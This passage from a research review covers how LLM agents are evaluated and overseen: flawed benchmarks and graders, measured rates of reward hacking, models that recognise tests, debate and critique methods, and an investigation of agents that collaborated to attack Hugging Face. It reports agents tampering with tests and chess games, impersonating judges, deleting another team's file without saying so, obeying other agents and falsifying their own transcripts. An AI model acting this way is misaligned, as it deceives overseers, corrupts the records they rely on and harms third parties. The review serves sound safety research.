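These calculations assume that runs are independent and resemble real use. An attacker who reuses any message that works violates both assumptions, and after any change to the model or its tools, the count of runs must start again from zero. Repeating the same tasks is a less obvious problem, because running five tasks 60 times each gives 300 runs but little evidence of how the agent would perform on a sixth.

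Agents that can see one another's work are not independent either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, or cheating to pass an automated check, with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer rejected the cheat.

The habit also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing each agent alone would miss how cheating spreads between them, and treating a network of 256 agents as 256 independent runs would make the result look much more certain than it is.

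### From finishing tasks to following rules

The first widely used benchmarks for LLM agents measured whether an agent could complete its tasks. *AgentBench* (2023) tested models in eight environments, including a command line, a database and an online shop. Dantas and colleagues place it among the six studies in their review with the lowest risk of bias. But a task completion score alone does not show whether the agent broke any rules.

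τ-bench gave the agent a policy to follow as well. Its shop is small enough to check exactly. According to *CAST* (2026), the retail part has 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, 7 of which can change data. The successor τ²-Bench added 114 telephone-support tasks, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes. Another extension, τ-trait, varies the customer's personality and adds a telehealth service.

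Many τ²-Bench tasks test whether the agent refuses requests that the policy forbids. *PolicyGuide* (2026) separates these from the tasks where the agent must make a change. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) gives the large number of refusal tasks as one reason to use the benchmark to compare ways of judging compliance.

Success rates have risen since the first tests. GPT-4o completed 35% of the original airline tasks. In the Soteria experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 64% of the τ²-Bench airline tasks without a guard. The two task sets are not identical, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

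Reliability has improved less. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and tested 15 models on two benchmarks. They measured four qualities separately from the success rate:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts.
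- **Robustness:** how much of its success rate the agent keeps when a tool times out, a database returns its fields in a different order or the user rephrases a request.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks a constraint, and how much harm it does when that happens.

For the first of these, the score for outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1, because a user knows what to expect from either. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores only 0.64.

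Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average because an agent that did the most serious kind of harm in 1% of its tasks would still score 0.99 for safety. Averaging that with its other scores would make a dangerous agent look excellent.

A study published in February 2026 found that overall reliability barely rose over 24 months of model releases, even as success rates improved, and that models from all the major developers had similar scores. The study excludes models released later that year and considers only ordinary variation and faults, not attacks.

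Strict rules can make a task impossible, which complicates testing whether agents obey them. In *Boundary-Bench*, coding agents work under increasingly strict security policies. *Permission Denied* (2026) explains that the benchmark's developers first run each task's known solution under the strictest policy. If the policy blocks that solution, they try to write one that complies. If the policy forbids something the task requires, no solution exists, so failing the task doesn't measure the agent's ability. Studies of runtime monitors need the same check, since a low success rate may mean that the rules left no permitted way to finish.

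### Faulty tasks and graders

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned only empty replies scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, more than the agent using GPT-4o. In some of these tasks, the right response is to refuse a request, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent with empty replies passed them because it correctly left the database unchanged, even though it hadn't applied any of the airline's rules.

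Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks for two kinds of validity. A benchmark has task validity if all agents with the ability being tested, and no others, can solve its tasks. It has outcome validity if its grader passes all successful work and no other work. Seven of the benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had problems in how their results were reported.

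Some benchmarks had severe flaws. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any job. KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics chips, overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests used too narrow a range of inputs. For example, the ReLU function outputs 0 for every negative number, so a program that always outputs 0 will pass if all the test inputs are negative.

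Graders also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark, then a standard test for coding agents. Its 500 tasks come from real bugs in open-source software, and experts had screened them in 2024. The auditors took 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

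In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test checked for a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features missing from the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematics program, but its tests covered three.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which the auditors chose because a strong model had difficulty solving them. The flawed tasks still make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. An agent that solved every task except these would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so little of the gap between that score and 100% could reflect programming ability.

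The models' training data also included some of the answers. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number. Training on the answers raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so readers can't work out a model's true ability from its published score.

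OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If both figures are right, at least a tenth of the benchmark consists of broken tasks that the best model passed. A model can pass a broken task because some of the faulty tests are too lenient, and because it may guess or remember a requirement that the task doesn't state.

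Small errors in a grader's code can spoil an entire benchmark. For *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked the graders of 267 tasks from existing agent benchmarks and had to discard 45 tasks. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of which were discarded because the grader counted skipped tests as passed. The researchers also asked 19 models to write graders, which failed to accept between 30% and 79% of valid solutions. The models had added requirements that the tasks did not contain.

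### How often agents cheat

Even a grader that works on honest attempts may fail when an agent looks for ways around it. Evidence of this behavior, called specification gaming, used to be anecdotal, but researchers now measure it. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won a normal game.

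In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating and found two main types. In solution contamination, an agent finds the answer somewhere it was not meant to look. GPT-5 solved three of 40 security puzzles by finding published answers online, and o3 solved one that way. In grader gaming, an agent satisfies the automatic check without doing the task. One task required GPT-4o to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but it flooded the server with random data instead.

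Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. The model o4-mini passed five of 498 programming tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but did not properly fix the bug, which raised its score by one percentage point. Attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one security puzzle, but none guessed correctly. Some agents rewrote the programming tests, but this had no effect because the grader restored the originals before scoring.

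AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model checked for cheating tried to cheat in some of the institute's cybersecurity tests. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which suggests that the details of training matter. A set-up mistake made one test impossible, and the model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, which set off a security alert.

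The Gray Swan tracker has the widest comparison. Its reward-hacking benchmark tests 20 models on 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and scores each model by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one failure in which an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

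Cheating here includes crossing a boundary or defeating the purpose of a task, as well as tampering with a score. Claude Opus 5.5's measured rate was 4.1%, and Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the best models could therefore change if the test were repeated, but chance can't explain the gap between 4% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

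These studies report different cheating rates because cheating depends on the situation as well as the model. Agents could not win Palisade's chess task fairly, but they could finish Gray Swan's tasks honestly. In Vaid's experiments, a third of agents cheated in the first round after learning that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A cheating rate of 0.8% is good evidence of how an agent would behave on tasks like Gray Swan's, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave under an impossible deadline.

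### Whether models recognise a test

A test represents real use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) examined whether models can tell the difference. They showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test transcript the higher probability 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both Gemini and people did better with transcripts of agents than with ordinary chats.

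A model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 not to act covertly, such as by hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model believes its work is real.

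Coding tests contain many clues that they are tests. In an example from OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2 was working on a task whose tests it could not see, and reasoned that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." It used this idea to guess an unstated requirement and passed a test that a competent programmer would probably have failed. Adding more tests of the same kind would not correct for this, because they would contain the same clues. The remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work, or to study records of real use.

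### What benchmarks are good for

A benchmark, like a statistical certificate, requires no access to the model's inner workings, so anyone who can pay to run two agents can compare them.

Some of the flaws above also matter less when comparing scores. If the same model runs with and without a monitor, impossible tasks lower both scores and any memorised answers raise both, so the difference between the scores is more trustworthy than either score. This is less true when comparing two different models, since one may have seen more of the answers in training.

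Faults in a benchmark can be repaired once someone looks for them. Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist, and applying it to the security benchmark CVE-Bench reduced the overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points. Language models now help find faults. OpenAI had programs built on language models examine the SWE-Bench Pro tasks before people did, and the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task was never "not broken".

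Benchmarks can reveal dangerous behaviour before a model reaches customers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test of the model. Agents had recently attacked real organisations, including the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, during evaluations. AISI therefore had another language model simulate the whole environment, so that no attack could reach a real target.

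GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The prompt had asked it to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, so knowing about the test did not prevent the behaviour. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such actions, so the results measure how often the model attempted attacks, not how often attacks would get past them in ordinary use.

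## Experiments on using models to check agents' work

Every benchmark task comes with a grader prepared in advance, but new work usually doesn't, so a person has to judge it, which raises the oversight problem. To address this, Irving and colleagues and Leike and colleagues each proposed in 2018 that models help with the judging. Researchers have since tested these ideas mostly on questions with known answers, so that they could tell whether the help worked.

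### How debate is meant to work

Irving and colleagues proposed training models on a game with four steps:

1. Two copies of a model each state an answer to a question.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which copy said the most true and useful things.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training strengthens whatever wins.

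In their example, Alice and Bob argue about where the user should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only this last point, without comparing every destination in the world.

A debate can be short even when the full argument is very long. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576 and gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must also be wrong. Bob picks a half he disputes, Alice splits it again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect players and a suitable judge, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that probably includes problems far harder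 than those whose answers are quick to check.

Debate depends on the central assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The judge also needs some evidence that neither side can fake. Two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss, for example, if nobody shows the coin. For an LLM agent, a trace recorded by the scaffold could serve as this evidence. Training an agent to take actions would require a separate debate for each one, since each action depends on the result of the last.

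The only experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them, it sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time. But the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start and couldn't lie about a pixel, whereas a debater using words can lie about the evidence.

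### What happened when researchers tried it

Early tests of debate in natural language used reading comprehension. The debaters could see a passage, and the judge could see only short quotations from it. Debate helped in several of these tests, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that it did not significantly beat asking the judge model directly when nothing was hidden from the judge. The debaters may have helped mainly by finding the right quotation, which is little use to someone who can see all of an agent's code but can't understand it.

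In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic say whether it agreed, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was right. They withheld no information from the judge. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score (an average over right and wrong solutions) by 7 to 16 points compared with giving the judge only the solver's defence. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions.

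In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successes involved the most capable models. A single critique worked as well as a critique followed by rebuttals, so the method could be run with less computation.

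Fewer experiments have used human judges. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technical topics. They arranged for about half to start with a false belief. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single model arguing for one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

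The gain is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and with about 90 members, its final score is still compatible with guessing. The evidence is better in a larger sample that also includes people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, where 61.3% chose correctly. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue from debate training that a system is safe. One of its assumptions is that human judgements reliably reward correct answers, and all these figures fall well short of that.

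Debate did not consistently help model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

All these tests used models that were already trained, although the 2018 proposal was about training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. In the baseline, the model earned a reward when the judge accepted its solution. It soon learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The share of correct answers fell even though the judge's approval rose.

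In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the known answers. It then stayed near its peak instead of falling as the baseline's did. This stability matters more than the two-point gain because, on a task without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training the baseline.

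The critic also cheated when it had no word limit, winning almost every exchange by writing at great length. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Adding a second round, in which the solver could reply, fixed much of this problem. Lying was therefore harder than refuting a lie only when the judge was good enough or the game had enough rounds. These results come from mathematics, where disputes have definite answers.

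### Recursive reward modelling

The proposal by Leike and colleagues starts from reward modelling, in which people rate an agent's results, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent trains on the predictions. The recursive version repeats this:

1. Train agent A₁ on a task simple enough for people to judge.
2. Use A₁ to help people judge a harder task, and train A₂ on their ratings.
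3. Use A₂ to help with a still harder task, and so on.

Suppose A₂'s task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistants trained in the first round summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel.

The method assumes that a model can learn what people want from their ratings and that judging a result is easier than producing it at every level. It also needs a complete list of things to judge. If no assistant checks whether the plot is copied from another book, the next agent may learn to copy. Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's small mistakes would grow from one level to the next.

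*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), an early large-scale attempt at using models to help check work, broke the task of summarising a book into fixed parts. A model first learned to summarise short passages, and its summaries then saved time for the people judging summaries of longer ones.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging gets easier at each level of critique. On 64 school mathematics questions, people working alone got 66.3% right. People who compared two earlier answers got 82.5%, and people who also compared two critiques of those answers got 90.6%. Part of this gain comes from the extra work. A majority vote among five separate answers, which takes about the same total effort as comparing the critiques, got 81.8%, or about six fewer questions right.

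They also showed people a model's answers to questions on which the model outperformed them. On hard mathematics questions, people alone scored 43.8% and the model alone scored 63.3%. People who read two of the model's answers scored 68.8%, a few questions better than the model alone. Adding the model's critiques raised this to 70.3%, but adding another level of critiques lowered it to 65.6%. There were so few questions that these last two changes may be due to chance.

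The way a model helps human checkers also affects the accuracy of the checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a model and a pool of online workers checked 1,918 sentences from AI answers for factual errors. The model judged 87.7% of them correctly, and a typical worker 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, a majority vote of workers was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using the workers' vote for those sentences and the model's judgment for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the workers the web evidence the model had found raised it to 91.3%.

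Showing workers the model's verdict and reasoning backfired because they made more mistakes when the model was wrong. Showing them evidence helped at first, but the benefit disappeared once they had practised. By then, showing them everything, including the model's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help. A company that tested such an assistant only once, with new staff, could easily misjudge how useful it would be later.

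### Trained verifiers

A trained verifier removes the person from each individual check. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the method for language models with a collection of 8,500 school problems. *V-STaR* (2024) describes how it works:

1. A language model writes many solutions to each training problem.
2. Each solution gets a label, correct or incorrect.
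3. A second language model, the verifier, learns from these examples to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.
4. For a new problem, the first model writes many solutions, and the program returns the one with the highest estimate.

Cobbe and colleagues found that using a verifier significantly improved results, and that this approach gained more from additional training data than the ordinary method of training a model on correct solutions.

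Sampling more solutions helps only as far as the verifier is reliable. Suppose 10% of a model's solutions are correct, and a simple verifier accepts every correct solution but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, it accepts all 100 correct ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted solutions are correct. If the program returns an accepted solution at random, its chance of success levels off at 69%:

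| Solutions sampled | Perfect verifier | Verifier that accepts 5% of wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% |
| 100 | more than 99% | 69% |

The limit is lower for harder problems. If only 1% of the solutions are correct, the same verifier accepts about five wrong ones for each correct one, and the success rate can't rise above 17%. If the model can't solve the problem at all, more attempts only make a false success more likely. With 20 attempts, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one wrong solution is 64%, and with 100 it is over 99%.

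The limit also applies to returning the solution with the highest score, because a rare wrong solution may score higher than any correct one. Such a solution is more likely to turn up in 1,000 samples than in ten, so accuracy can fall as the number of samples grows.

The method also has a practical limit for agents, because it suits work that stays in draft until a person or program has chosen a version. A coding agent can write 100 versions of a program and discard 99, but an agent that makes payments can't make 100 and keep only one.

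### Models as judges

Developers often skip the special training and ask a language model whether an agent's work is acceptable. To test such a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with people's. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which the two agree, but it can mislead when most runs are acceptable.

Suppose people and a model each pass 90 of 100 runs, but the model passes six that people failed and fails six that people passed. The two agree on 88 runs, but they would have agreed on 82 on average if each had passed 90% of runs at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be, which here gives (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The model also passed six of the ten runs that people failed, and a company would care most about that figure.

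Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues in which strong models, used as judges, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. The models also consistently favoured answers in certain positions, longer answers, and answers they had written themselves. Researchers can reduce the position bias by running each comparison in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did with their debates. The other biases are harder to remove, because a long answer may really be better.

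Agreement about preferences doesn't show that a model can judge a whole agent run. A run may contain dozens of tool calls, and a single missing confirmation can change the verdict. In the studies covered in earlier sections, people often disagreed with the model that Rosa and colleagues used to check planning files, and the prompted verifier in *The Verifier Tax* hardly improved safe success.

A few studies have models check an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, but the evidence is limited. Dantas and colleagues rate one such study, on plans for robots and other embodied agents, as having a high risk of bias. Studies in that group commonly test in only one domain or use a model as the judge without known answers to compare it with.

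A model that judges agent runs also has to read untrusted text, because the agent wrote much of what the judge reads. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solutions that impersonated the judge were in effect prompt injections, which nobody had designed and which the model learned to write because they earned rewards.

### Asking a model to write the check

A model can write a program to judge each run instead of judging it directly. People can read such a program, test it and run it on every future attempt. *VerifierBench*, by Yin and colleagues, measures how well models write these programs. The model receives the instructions and environment that an agent would get to do the task, and writes a program that returns "pass" or "fail" for any attempt. The benchmark has 222 tasks, including customer service, app use and software repair.

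The researchers then run each program on attempts that the model has never seen. Of these 4,993 attempts, 1,566 are valid and 3,427 are invalid. The valid ones include unusual but permitted ways of doing the task. The invalid ones include ordinary mistakes, half-finished work and 798 deliberate attempts to fool the check.

The main score is the percentage of valid attempts accepted plus the percentage of invalid attempts rejected, minus 100. A perfect program scores 100, and one that always gives the same verdict scores 0. With the same scaffold, 19 models scored between 10.6 and 62.1. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, accepting 67.4% of valid attempts and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 with that scaffold and 66.2 with Anthropic's own, which was the highest score overall. More reasoning made little difference to GPT-6 Astra's score.

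Every model was better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work. On average, the programs accepted 79.2% of valid attempts when the task was to make the right tool calls, 40.2% for software repairs and 27.7% when they had to check the resulting state of a database or app. In the records Yin and colleagues analysed, about nine in ten wrong rejections came from programs that rejected every attempt at a task, good or bad.

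In two cases, the checking program rejected valid attempts because it relied on an incomplete list. In a retail task, the agent had to identify three office items in an order. The program's keyword list for such items left out headphones, so it counted two and rejected all nine valid attempts. In a banking task, the program's list of allowed tools left out a harmless look-up, and it again rejected all nine valid attempts.

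The models had tested their programs, but not in a way that could reveal these faults. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty programs. In eight cases, the model had tried only solutions that its own mistaken rule allowed. In the other eight, it submitted the program without ever having seen a correct solution pass. The researchers chose these 16 because they had failed, so the even split can't be used to estimate how common each fault is. A company could catch the worst programs by running them once on work it already knows to be good.

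### Shared blind spots

A common objection to all these methods is that a checker may miss the same mistakes that the agent makes, especially if both use the same model. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of its runs. A checker that independently misses one mistake in ten leaves 1% of runs with an undetected mistake, and a second such checker reduces that to 0.1%. But if half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the agent and both checkers share, at least 5% of runs will have an undetected mistake, however many copies of the checker are used.

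Wen and colleagues had two models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, review pairs of answers to a question and then give their own. Qwen answered correctly 98.4% of the time when both answers were right, 55.5% when only one was, and 1.1% when both were wrong. Gemma answered correctly 13.6% of the time when both were wrong. The reviews were therefore almost useless when both answers were wrong, which is when they were most needed. Shared blind spots aren't the only reason for the low figures, since questions with two wrong answers tend to be hard. Both models are also small and old by now.

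Mixing models in a panel of judges helps somewhat. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven model judges, prompting some with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. The judges voted on a debate, discussed it, and voted again. In panels of copies of one model, 16.5% of the outvoted judges who were right switched to the wrong answer, while 8.6% of those who were wrong switched to the right one. In panels of different models with different personas, 11.1% of the outvoted judges who were right switched, as did 27.8% of those who were wrong.

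The usual reply is that checking is easier than doing, so even a checker with the same weaknesses as the agent will catch mistakes the agent couldn't avoid. Several results above support this, including the one in which people improved on a stronger model's answers. But how much easier checking is depends on what the checker has to do, and writing a checking program can in one respect be harder than doing the task. Yin and colleagues point out that an agent needs to find only one valid solution, whereas the program must accept all of them, including ones its author never thought of.

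Judging a single answer can also require doing the task again. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. Finding a faulty step didn't settle this, because a faulty argument can still reach the right number, so the judge then had to solve the problem itself.

Checking is easier when a mistake leaves evidence that anyone can easily test. In the programming tasks of Elasky and colleagues, a critic could give an input for which the program would produce the wrong output. Running the program on that input shows whether the criticism is correct, even if the critic is unreliable or is the same model that wrote the program. The judge has no such test when the criticism is only that a refund was "unreasonable".

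## Incident investigations and studies of agents in use

Researchers chose the conditions for the experiments described so far. Evidence about agents in use comes from incident investigations, cases that companies decide to publish, surveys of developers and logs of everyday activity. This evidence is valuable because nobody designed the situations to test a theory. But these sources cover only part of what happened, and the company whose agent misbehaved often decides which part they cover.

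### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of security tasks. In each task, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but many found a way to leave messages for one another, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

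OpenAI later let three outside investigators study the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, worked for the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

They had two main records. One was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and reassembling them left just over 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, which are traces that also include the reasoning an agent wrote before each action. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

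OpenAI searched its ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's address and found it in 1,196 of them, which is consistent with the figure of about 1,200 agents on the board. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents look for who wrote each one. The AI agents found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases and linked six more messages to an agent in the set.

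The figure of about 700 attackers is less certain. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and flagged those in which an agent attacked Hugging Face or did work that clearly served the attack. A narrower definition of joining the attack would give a smaller number, and the model may have misclassified some transcripts.

The investigators' findings depended heavily on which records they had. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Those transcripts held roughly 30% of the messages about the attack. The investigators first learned on the third visit, with the larger set, that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

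### Why the agents attacked

The Decoder reported that OpenAI had first said the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR concluded instead that most of them were trying to find out how the scoring worked.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They had also read the benchmark's paper and expected a second check, of their transcripts, that would fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected.

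The investigators used AI agents to tag the motives in 100 transcripts, all from agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. One agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
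| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When each agent was tagged with only one main motive, about 60% were tagged as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as trying to find solutions or transcripts. These motives are hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's transcript to see how the scorer had treated it. The investigators also did not have time to check the tags carefully. The 60% figure is therefore less reliable than the conclusion that the scorer mattered to nearly all of these agents.

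Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did so.

### What the investigators could not establish

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. This raises the risk of shared blind spots described in the previous section, and nobody had the right answers to check the model's reading against.

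The model made errors of that kind. One agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model, asked to review the matter, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the submission. METR found no sign that the model was lying but doubted that it would have noticed a lie.

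In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, an agent had falsified the record of a tool call, for example by making it show a different command from the one that ran. The falsifications the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, and more skilful ones might go undetected, so 96 is a minimum. Checks during and after a run both depend on an accurate trace, and these agents had learned to interfere with the system that produced it.

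The investigation also had a narrow scope. OpenAI set its dates, and OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep certain information, including activity logs, and give investigators that information and access to the system on request. METR got the logs, but OpenAI had shut down the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, so METR could not rerun any part of the incident under changed conditions to find a cause.

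OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report before publication. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the cases METR marks. METR also admits that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions. The report is strong evidence of what the agents did in one week, since the board and the transcripts largely confirm each other, but much weaker evidence of why they did it.

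### Early problems in one incident

The break-in shows several of the seven problems, most clearly the problem of many agents. METR judged that the group achieved results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved, even running for a very long time, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Testing each agent alone would have missed this. The proofs for an unknown number of agents, covered in an earlier section, would not have helped either, because they require identical agents with very simple interactions.

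The environment problem was the false assumption that the agents were isolated. They shared a service that let them communicate, so a proof that one isolated agent could do no harm would have been valid but useless. The specification problem was more ordinary. Many tasks were impossible, and nothing in the set-up rewarded an agent for reporting this.

Untrusted text contributed to the incident even though there was no outside attacker, because agents read requests from strangers on the board and carried them out as if they were instructions. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behavior, but the question was out of scope. Oversight failed first when nobody noticed the attack in time, and again when the investigators had to rely on a model they did not fully trust.

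### Cases that OpenAI chose to publish

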